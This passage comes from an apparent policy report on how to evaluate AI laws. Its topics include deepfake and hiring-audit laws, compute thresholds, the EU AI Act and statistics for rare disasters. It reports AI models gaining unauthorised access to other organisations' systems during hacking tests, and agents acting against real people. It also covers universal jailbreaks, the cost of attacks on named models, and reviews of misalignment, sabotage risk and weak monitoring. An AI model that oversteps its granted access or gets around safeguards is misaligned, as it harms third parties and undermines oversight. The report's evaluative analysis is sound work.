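Laws against sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images or videos of real people) also suit comparisons between states. Many punish the person who makes or shares the image rather than the company whose software made it, and that person is often a classmate or former partner living in the same state as the victim. States also acted at different times. California gave victims a right to sue from January 2020, and Minnesota's law took effect in August 2023.

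Police reports are a poor outcome measure, since making something a crime gives victims a reason to report it. Anonymous surveys that ask students whether anyone has made such an image of them would be better, but they need to be large. Suppose 5 percent of students say yes, and researchers survey 1,000 students in each of two states before and after one adopts a law. Sampling error alone gives the difference-in-differences estimate a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the minimum detectable effect is almost 4 points. The law would have to prevent more than three-quarters of cases for researchers to detect its effect reliably. To detect a halving, they would need to survey about 2,400 students per state in each round.

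In May 2025, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent, and from May 2026 it required platforms to remove them on request. State laws passed since May 2025 add less than earlier ones did, so they are less useful as natural experiments. Researchers can instead compare states that already had their own law with states that didn't, where the federal law should have changed more. This works only if surveys from before May 2025 asked about sexual deepfakes and recorded each student's state.

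### Hiring tools and Local Law 144

The oldest AI law with a body of research about it is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses certain tools to score or screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools every year, and must post the results and notify applicants.

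The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with a ratio of 0.3.

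For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. These low counts don't necessarily mean that most employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The paper's title refers to the resulting uncertainty about a missing audit, which could mean that the employer is breaking the law, that it doesn't use such a tool or that it has decided the law doesn't apply.

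The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool the law covers, which nobody knows. If 10 percent did (about 39 employers), the 18 posted audits would mean that 46 percent complied. If half did, the rate would be 9 percent, and if all did, it would be under 5 percent.

Even the posted audits are weak evidence about discrimination. An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it, because a federal discrimination case can cost much more than the city's fines. Nearly all the ratios in the students' sample were above 0.8, which is what we would expect either if employers with worse results kept them private or if the tools were fair.

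Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. Most of the published results were consistent with the 0.8 guideline, but many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and the true ratios could often have been below 0.8 if those applicants had fared badly. If their example included another 20 women who did not state their sex, and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

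Gerchick and colleagues also noticed that employers and auditors were replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. The city keeps no public archive, so anyone comparing a tool's results over time might have found the earlier audits gone. The researchers saved copies and published the data, which later evaluators can use.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. City officials had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75 percent of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department, so a low number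 of complaints did not show that employers were complying.

None of this tests whether the law reduced discrimination. To test that, researchers could send employers pairs of fictitious applications with the same qualifications but names that suggest a different race or sex, and count how many lead to an interview. They would need to do this in New York City and in comparable cities, before and after the law. It is too late to collect data from before July 2023, but the city department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. If researchers begin before enforcement improves, they can test the effect of enforcing the law, though not of passing it.

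Illinois and Colorado offer new opportunities to measure the effects of AI laws. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since 1 January 2026 Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses. Colorado's new rules on automated decisions are due to take effect a year later. But software vendors often sell the same tool nationwide, so an improvement made for Illinois may also reach applicants in Indiana. Employers can also stop using the tools, as some did in New York according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Any change in discrimination would then depend on how fairly people make the same decisions, and an evaluator who studied only the software still in use would miss it. New York City may produce useful data on this, because the City Council's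 *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

### Revenue and computing thresholds

Thresholds in a law let researchers compare companies rather than places. SB 53's revenue threshold is $500 million. A developer with $510 million in revenue is probably much like one with $490 million, except that it must publish a safety framework. Comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff is called a regression discontinuity design. It can be very convincing when hundreds of cases fall near the cutoff, as with students who narrowly pass or fail an exam.

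There are far too few frontier developers to measure a law's effect by comparing the companies it covers with those just below its threshold. Suppose a law covers two developers, three others fall just below the threshold, and the two covered ones have the best safety records of the five. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so even if the law had no effect, the covered pair would have the best records one time in ten. The clearest possible result would therefore still miss the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance.

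The computing threshold offers more cases because it applies to models, and a company may have several. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Models between the two thresholds fall under the EU's stricter duties but do not by themselves bring their developer under California's law. Researchers could run the same safety tests on models above and below a threshold. However, a model trained with more computing power is usually more capable, and a developer that builds safeguards for its largest model is likely to reuse them on its smaller ones.

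Developers can also choose which side of a threshold to be on. If many models used just under 10²⁶ operations, that would suggest companies were avoiding the law, and those models would no longer make a fair comparison. This is hard to check because developers often keep their computing figures secret. Miller and colleagues consider it a weakness that changing the American thresholds requires a new statute, whereas the EU can adjust its own more easily. This rigidity may be bad for safety, but it helps evaluators because the same rule decides who is covered every year.

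### The same duty with different start dates

The American frontier laws start at different times, but this helps researchers measure their effects less than it did with breach laws, because the same companies fall under all of them. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Officials could check whether reports to California also start arriving within 72 hours, but outsiders could not, because the reports are confidential. The comparison would show whether a strict deadline in one state speeds up reporting in another, but not whether anyone is safer.

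The EU's AI Act offers a more useful difference in dates. Providers of general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 have had to comply from the start, while providers of earlier models have until 2 August 2027. Tracking the older models would be more informative than comparing them with newer ones, which tend to be better at everything, so that the comparison would mostly measure technical progress. Testers could put the same dangerous requests to each older model every month through 2027. If the models' safeguards improved around August, while those of similar models outside the EU's rules did not, the deadline would be a plausible cause. Companies may spoil this test by retiring old models instead of bringing them into compliance.

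Incident reports are unlikely to provide the outcome measure for such a comparison. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that reports of serious incidents go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody is required to combine or publish them.

### Products that Europeans received late or not at all

Companies have sometimes kept AI products out of the EU. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, and in 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama models that could interpret images. Researchers could use the Bard delay to compare people in the EU with people in Britain, where the chatbot was already available. The best outcome to measure would be a harm closely tied to the missing product.

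This comparison measures the effect of not having a product, which removes its benefits along with its harms, rather than the effect of making it safer. The delays also had more to do with data protection than with AI safety law. And Europeans who could not use Bard could still use ChatGPT, so their overall use of chatbots may not have differed much.

Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI at the end of March 2023, and the company blocked ChatGPT for Italian users until 28 April. Because the block was sudden and affected only one country, neighbouring countries make a good comparison group. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by Kreitmeir and Raschky, uses hourly records from more than 8,000 GitHub users to compare the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first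 two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block increased, as did the use of software that could bypass it.

The study shows that this design can detect an effect within days if the outcome is frequent and well recorded. Safety outcomes seldom are, and four weeks is too short to count rare harms. People also quickly found ways around the block, so finding no change in harm would have been weak evidence that ChatGPT was harmless. When the service returned, OpenAI asked Italian users to confirm their age. Comparing teenagers' use in Italy and France from then on would have come closer to testing a safety rule.

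### Laws that legislators postponed, courts suspended or Congress might override

Colorado's general AI law shows how uncertain a start date can be. The state enacted it on 17 May 2024, to take effect on 1 February 2026, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Legislators later moved the date to 30 June. In April 2026 a federal court suspended enforcement, and in May the governor signed a narrower replacement, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

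An evaluator who relied on the original text of Colorado's law would look for an effect from February 2026, when no law was in force. That date is still useful as a check. Suppose researchers find that hiring discrimination in Colorado fell by 4 percent, relative to other states, after the new law starts in 2027. If the same method also shows a 4 percent fall after February 2026, it is probably picking up something other than enforcement, such as an unrelated trend or employers preparing for a law they expected. Asking employers when they changed their tools would help distinguish between these two explanations.

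EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the replacement law exempts many industries likely to use automated decisions. Exempt companies in Colorado could serve as a second comparison group, since they share the state's economy with the companies the law covers. But legislators may have exempted them because other laws already regulate them, or because they lobbied well. Researchers would therefore need to check that the two groups followed similar trends before the law took effect.

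A court order blocking a law is in some ways a better natural experiment than a repeal, because its timing depends on judges rather than on how well the law is working. It still isn't random, since companies choose which laws to challenge and probably pick the most burdensome. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has sued to stop New York's social media warning law, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has blocked a similar measure in Colorado. If New York's law survives while Colorado's stays blocked, researchers could compare teenagers in the two states. These cases also matter to evaluators of chatbot laws, because the warnings could affect the same teenagers.

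Federal action could end many state AI laws at once. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to work towards a single national standard, and on 9 January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026). By June Congress had another bill before it to override those laws. Two similar attempts had already failed, including one that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1, as The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reports.

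If Congress overrode the state laws, evaluators could compare states that lost a law with states that never had one. Suppose chatbots refer suicidal users to a crisis line in 60 percent of test conversations in every state. The rate rises to 80 percent in states that adopt a law, falls back to 60 percent when Congress overrides it, and never changes elsewhere. The law probably caused the rise, because an unrelated cause would have to appear and disappear on the same dates and in the same states. If the rate stayed at 80 percent after the override, the result would be ambiguous, because a company may keep a safeguard once it has built it. The prospect of federal action can also weaken a law before Congress overrides it, by giving companies a reason to wait rather than comply.

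### What before-and-after tests have found

The broadest attempts so far to measure the effects of AI rules have used no comparison group. Abraham and colleagues examined 17 events involving autonomous vehicles: eight regulatory actions, three fatal crashes, three company decisions and three product launches. They compared average incident levels in the AI Incident Database in the six months before and after each event. After adjusting for the number of statistical tests, they found no significant change for any of the events.

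The researchers give individual results for only seven events, two of them regulatory. Incidents fell by 1.17 standard deviations after the federal road safety regulator's first policy on automated vehicles in 2016, and rose by 1.97 after its second in 2017. Of the eight events the researchers expected to reduce incidents, three came before a fall, four before a rise and one before no clear change, a pattern similar to what chance would produce.

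Abraham and colleagues call the null result informative and suggest that companies react to crashes so fast that the harm and the response cancel out within six months. That may have happened after an Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian in March 2018, since Uber suspended testing within days. But the test assigns the crash and the suspension to the same month and gives the same estimate for both, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations, so it cannot separate their effects.

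A simpler explanation is that the test had little chance of detecting any effect. The database averaged 0.62 incidents a month, with a variance of 0.75. If months are independent, the difference between two six-month averages has a standard error of √(0.75/6 + 0.75/6), or 0.5 incidents a month. The minimum detectable effect is about 1.4 incidents a month, more than twice the average. Even a rule that ended every recorded incident would lower the monthly average by only 0.62, which the test would probably miss.

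Even a simple before-and-after comparison can detect an abrupt change if the records are complete. In October 2023, California suspended the permit of Cruise, a robotaxi company, which then stopped driving. In the state's mandatory reports, Cruise's collisions dropped from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none. In the news-based database, incidents rose slightly because the story attracted so much coverage. The drop in the mandatory reports is convincing evidence that the suspension had an effect, because nothing else was likely to end one company's collisions that month. It doesn't show that Cruise's cars became safer, because they were no longer being driven.

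Abraham and colleagues applied a similar test to 22 laws, company policies and international agreements on deepfakes, comparing the three months before and after each. They found a significant fall after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, and no significant change after California's 2020 laws or after the EU's AI Act entered into force. They conclude that rules aimed at platforms can work, but that broad frameworks cannot reach anonymous users.

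The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. The database recorded 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around 2020, so the six months around TikTok's policy probably contained one or two. The incidents were also worldwide, so a Texas law on election deepfakes could have worked perfectly without visibly changing the total. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 but required nothing until its first prohibitions applied in February 2025. Abraham and colleagues describe the results as associations in time and note that other events or existing trends may explain them.

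They also found a significant increase in risk after Facebook launched a contest in December 2019 to improve deepfake detection. California's laws and Facebook's ban followed about a month later, so about two of the three months after the launch also came after those events. A test without a comparison group cannot show which of the events, if any, affected risk.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) checks 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 against nine provisions of the AI Act, the GDPR and an American voluntary framework. Compliance with the AI Act was 17 times as high for incidents that a company detected itself as for the rest. According to the study, selection may explain this, since companies that monitor their systems well are probably more careful in general. Companies' duties after release also tend to include monitoring, so a company that detects its own incident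 may be partly compliant by definition. The data contain only incidents that occurred, so they cannot show how many the rules prevented.

The table ranks the opportunities from most to least credible, assuming that researchers collect the right data in time.

| Opportunity | Covered / not covered | Most suitable outcome | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State chatbot laws starting in 2027 | Users in adopting states / users elsewhere | Bots' responses in scripted conversations | Companies apply the rules nationwide |
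| 2. Court orders or federal action that end a state law | States that lose a law / states that never had one | Same as for the original law | Companies keep their safeguards; a federal rule starts on the same day |
| 3. State laws on sexual deepfakes before May 2025 | Students in adopting states / students elsewhere | Anonymous student surveys | Small samples; no baseline |
| 4. Hiring rules in Illinois and Colorado, and stricter enforcement in New York City | Local employers / similar employers elsewhere | Interview rates for matched fictitious applications | Vendors change tools nationwide; employers drop the tools |
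| 5. The EU's 2027 deadline for older models | Older models in the EU / similar models outside its rules | Monthly safety tests | Companies retire the models; few models to study |
| 6. Products blocked or delayed in Europe | People without the product / people in nearby countries with it | Frequent harms tied to the product | Workarounds and rival products; short duration |
| 7. Revenue and computing thresholds | Companies or models just above / just below | Safety practices and test results | Too few cases; companies stay below on purpose |
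| 8. Before-and-after tests of single events | Everyone after the event / the same group before it | Complete mandatory records | Any other change at the same time |
| 9. State comparisons for frontier laws | Residents of California, New York or Illinois / residents elsewhere | None that differs by state | Developers release the same model everywhere |

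## Judging rules against disasters too rare to count

Even if developers released safer models only in the states that require them, counting disasters would not show whether the frontier laws work. An evaluator could wait centuries for enough incidents to cross the laws' threshold of 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

### What a quiet decade shows

If disasters happen independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, and nobody overlooks one, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−λ*n*). The 95 percent upper bound on λ is the rate at which *n* years without a disaster would have a 5 percent chance. Setting e^(−λ*n*) equal to 0.05 gives λ*n* = ln 20, which is about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

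One year without a disaster under SB 53 rules out only rates above three disasters a year. Ten such years rule out rates above three a decade. It would take 300 such years to rule out a rate above one a century.

Detecting a change in the rate is harder still. Suppose the rate is λ₁ before a law and λ₂ after it, and the evaluator has *n* years of data on each side. The expected difference in the number of disasters is (λ₁ − λ₂)*n*. The variance of such a count equals its average, so the standard error of the difference is √((λ₁ + λ₂)*n*). For an 80 percent chance of detection, the difference has to be 2.8 standard errors, as with any minimum detectable effect. Solving for *n* gives:

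*n* = 7.84 × (λ₁ + λ₂) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)²

Detecting a fall from two disasters a year to one would take about 23.5 years of data (7.84 × 3 ÷ 1) before the law and the same after it.

| Illustrative rate before the law | Rate after | Years of data needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a year | 10 a year | 2.35 |
| 2 a year | 1 a year | 23.5 |
| 1 in 5 years | 1 in 10 years | 235 |
| 1 in 50 years | 1 in 100 years | 2,350 |

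Every row requires the same number of disasters, about 47 before the law and 23 or 24 after it, so the rows differ only in the length of the wait. The assumption of a constant disaster rate also fails long before the wait is over. Frontier models did not exist in the middle of 2002, 23.5 years before SB 53 took effect.

An official who can't wait could ask how much a decade without a disaster should change their mind. Suppose they think a law is equally likely to leave the rate at one disaster in 50 years or to halve it. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 82 percent if the law does nothing and 90 percent if it works, so such a decade would raise the probability that it works from 50 percent to about 52. Exactly one disaster in those ten years would lower the probability to about 36 percent. Neither outcome is strong evidence about whether the law works, although a disaster would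 probably end the political debate over it.

### When one event outweighs the rest

If an evaluator adds up losses instead of counting disasters, a single event can decide the result. Suppose 999 incidents cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion. The average loss is about $11 million with the large incident and $1 million without it. A law that prevented half of the small incidents would reduce total losses by less than 5 percent, and the comparison would depend almost entirely on whether the large one happened before or after the law.

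Losses from some hazards, such as earthquakes, roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest loss. A lower α makes extreme losses more likely. If α were 1.1, the costliest one in 1,000 incidents would account for 53 percent of expected losses. A study of 100 incidents would have a 90 percent chance of including none of these, so its average loss would usually be far too low whether or not the regulation worked. When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the usual formula for the standard error no longer applies.

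Nobody knows whether losses from AI follow this pattern. A cautious evaluator would report how many incidents exceed each of several sizes rather than rely on the average.

### Near misses as evidence

A precursor is a recorded failure or near miss that could have led to a disaster but did not. Precursors are much more common than disasters, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used them to estimate accident probabilities since 1979. Plant operators must report certain faults. For the serious ones, analysts mark the broken equipment as failed in a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too and let the reactor core overheat.

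Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two backup generators does not start. If the other generator has a one in 50 chance of failing, and the crew then has a one in 20 chance of not restoring power in time, the chance of core damage is one in 1,000. The commission calls an event a precursor if that chance is above one in a million, and a significant precursor if it reaches one in 1,000.

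Adding up the accident probabilities of a year's precursors gives an expected number of accidents, which can fall after a new rule even if no accident happens. But a single event can dominate the total, as it can with financial losses. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only its thin inner lining. Analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which adds as much to the total as 60 precursors with a chance of 1 in 10,000 each.

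There have been too few meltdowns to check these totals against real accidents. The inputs are better supported, because engineers have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail.

A simple count of near misses is less useful. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it warns that because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often something happens. Even official incident records can mislead. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared American airlines in the 1990s and found no sign that carriers with more nonfatal incidents had higher passenger death rates. If anything, their death rates were lower. One possible reason is that careful airlines notice and record more incidents.

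AI companies have begun to report their own precursor incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while being tested for hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

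The number of incidents Anthropic found depended on how thoroughly it searched. It found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and a fourth in August in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Finding all four incidents again is only modestly reassuring, because a scan that caught just 47 percent of such incidents would still catch all four about 5 percent of the time. This test therefore can't rule out, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that the scan misses half of them. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner and resulted from the same mistake. Fixing that mistake could reduce the count from four to zero without changing how the models behave.

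The nuclear method would require estimating the chance that a break-in like these kills 50 people. That chance depends on which system the model reaches, whether it keeps going and how soon someone notices, and there are no failure rates for any of these. Developers also replace their models so often that a rate measured on one might not hold for the next.

It would be just as hard to credit a law with a fall in AI precursors, because companies and testers respond to the incidents themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident in which AI agents acted against real people during a hacking test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs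 such tests. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing some of their training after the recent incidents. A before-and-after study of any law that took effect that autumn would have credited the law with changes like these.

### Time needed to defeat safeguards

A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. AISI found one in every system it tested, but some took its experts much longer to find than others. The largest contrast in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is between two models released six months apart. The later one took 40 times as much expert effort. Davies, an AISI researcher, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

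This outcome is attractive to an evaluator because outsiders can measure it in days, without waiting for rare events. A 40-fold change is also harder to mistake for noise than a fall from four incidents to two, although the 40-fold figure comes from comparing only two models.

Some evidence supports part of the link to disaster. AISI found that people without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 34 percent of the other group would have. So what a model will explain can matter. But carrying out an attack takes much more than writing a protocol, and AISI cautions that its tests leave out some of the factors that determine real-world impact.

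For everyday harms, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are, so that test results better reflect real exposure. One model they examined refused 85 percent of sexual requests and 81 percent of violent or extremist ones. Sexual requests made up 5.9 percent of real conversations and violent or extremist ones 0.8 percent, so the formula gives about 9 answered sexual requests per 1,000 conversations and 1.5 violent or extremist ones. (Their published table puts violence well ahead, which does not follow from their own inputs.) The correction does little for catastrophic misuse, where the harm may come from one determined person among a billion users.

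Such a person can also choose the weakest model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of four companies' models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but an attacker could get such help from either xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. A law that made the two strongest models ten times harder to misuse would greatly raise the average resistance to misuse but might not prevent any attacks. Davies adds that models whose weights anyone can download are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

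Companies could raise the time without making their models much safer, by training against the attacks they know testers use. They may also focus on the types of misuse that testers check, and Davies reports that biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock while other harmful content took 10 minutes. Prioritizing biological misuse may be sensible, but readers can learn little about individual categories from a single headline figure.

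The time needed to defeat a model's safeguards also depends on the attackers' methods, which improve. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that works on the best-defended systems. A fall in the time needed could therefore reflect better attacks rather than worse safeguards. Testers can separate the two by trying each new method on old models. Suppose that defeating last year's model took 2 hours last year, and defeating this year's model takes 2 hours now. If the new methods defeat last year's model in half an hour, safeguards have become four times as strong, even though the reported time is still 2 hours.

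A law could plausibly affect this measure. Davies finds that a model's capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks (*R*² = 0.097). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI attributing the differences mostly to how much effort and money companies put into defences, both of which a law can require.

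But the 40-fold improvement came before SB 53 took effect, since AISI's report covers only models released up to October 2025. If the law had taken effect between the two releases, a before-and-after comparison would have made it look highly effective. Companies may have made some of the improvement in preparation for laws they expected, but the test results can't show this.

### What outside reviewers can judge

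An outside reviewer can weigh several kinds of evidence together, including some that never becomes public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The most useful of these reviews for an evaluator covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's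 monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. That May, METR (2026) had similarly found the company's own evidence inadequate, but accepted that the risk from models automating AI research was very low because other evidence showed that the model was not capable enough.

In judging a law, the reason a risk is low matters more than the finding that it is low. A law that requires safeguards deserves no credit when the risk is low because the model is weak, and this safety disappears as models improve.

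A risk rating can rise even while a law is working. In this illustration, risk is the chance that a model can cause a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that safeguards fail to stop it.

| Illustrative case | Model is capable | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| After the law | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Same later year, without the law | 40% | 50% | 20% |

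The law halves the risk, but anyone comparing the first two rows would conclude that the law had doubled it. A similar comparison is already possible with real ratings. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that by August 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, the company's rating for the closely related risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low". It would be a mistake to blame the law for that rise. A reviewer could help by rating each model twice, once as it stands and once without the safeguards that the law led the company to add.

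Reviews depend heavily on what the company shows the reviewer. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing and the conclusions stayed the same. METR had much more access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

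The extra access seemed to make a difference. METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

A company could make its reviews look better by choosing what to share or when to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR let companies withdraw without any announcement and avoided inviting comparisons between them. Those terms probably helped get four rivals to take part, but they make the results hard to use for evaluating a law. If companies with bad results can leave quietly, the published reviews will make the industry look safer than it is.

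*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for such reviews. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper says that the top two levels are not yet feasible and that the first reflects the best current practice. It also warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. A finding can also be wrong from the start if the review misses an existing problem. Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Any assessment in that period that relied on the filter was too favourable.

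### Scoring forecasts of disasters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its claims with words such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Nobody can check afterwards whether "unlikely" was right, but a numerical forecast, such as 2 percent, can at least be scored. An expert can forecast the risk both with a law and without it.

A common method is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20 percent scores 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.64 if the event occurs. Forecasters can expect their best score when they announce the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but announces *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

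The score is of little use for rare disasters. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1 percent a year and another at 0.1 percent, and the first is right. The next ten years have about a 90 percent chance of passing without a disaster, and if they do, the second expert will have the better score. A single disaster would give the first expert a lead that the second would need about 180 disaster-free years to make up.

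Experts can instead build a record on questions that resolve sooner. They might forecast how many incidents California's first summary will contain, or whether testers will defeat the next major model in under an hour. Once enough questions resolve, an evaluator can check calibration, meaning whether events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Checking small probabilities takes many questions. An evaluator would need about 1,000 forecasts of 1 percent to show reliably that the events happen 2 percent of the time. Even a good record is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting disasters, which may have different causes from the events in these questions.

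Forecasts are the only substitute here that can directly address what would have happened without the law, but half of each forecast can never be checked. If an expert gives a 2 percent chance of some serious incident next year with a law and 3 percent without it, and the law stays in force, nobody learns whether the 3 percent was right. Pending court cases could partly solve this problem. Before a ruling, experts could forecast safety test results both for the case where a judge blocks the law and for the case where it survives, and the evaluator would score whichever forecast applied. Over many rulings, this would show whether the experts can predict the effects of laws on early outcomes, but not whether they can predict the effects on catastrophes.

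Forecasts are also easy to influence without any change in safety. A company can publish encouraging test results, and the experts making the forecasts may have worked for the company or hope to. Collecting forecasts anonymously, from people with a track record on shorter-term questions, would reduce this problem.

### Whether the substitutes are good enough

The case for relying on these measures is that legislators have to decide anyway. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence for AI policy should include not only observed harm but also modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison, partly because the science of evaluating AI is immature. On this view, legislators who required a count of disasters as proof could not act until disasters had happened.

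A decision to adopt a law can also be sound without proof that the law works. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and that a law costs companies $30 million a year. The expected loss without the law is $200 million a year, so the law covers its cost if it lowers the risk by 15 percent, to 1.7 percent a year. The substitutes only have to make a reduction of that size believable. If safeguards that once took minutes to defeat now take hours, and a reviewer with access confirms that the law was the reason, many officials would reasonably believe that the law had lowered the risk that much.

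One objection is that the 15 percent would still be a guess. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on the tests. She thinks it is premature to talk about auditing and verifying companies' safety claims while there is so little agreement on what would count as evidence. The example above also treats the 2 percent as known, but experts disagree widely about it.

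Bad measures can also do harm. If a law lowers the risk from each use of a model by 20 percent, but good test results persuade officials to allow twice as many risky uses, the total risk rises by 60 percent. AI regulators have nothing comparable to the decades of equipment records behind the nuclear regulator's probabilities, so they have less reason to relax other precautions when a score improves.

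The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. The substitutes can be enough to justify keeping or strengthening an inexpensive law, but removing another protection because the law is thought to be working would take much stronger evidence. The substitutes also reveal failure better than success. When testers can get past a model's safeguards for under $300, seven months after California's law took effect, the law has plainly not made that model's safeguards secure. But even if a model withstands the same test, a disaster could still come from another model, a stolen copy or a danger that nobody tested for.

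## Planning the evaluation before a law takes effect

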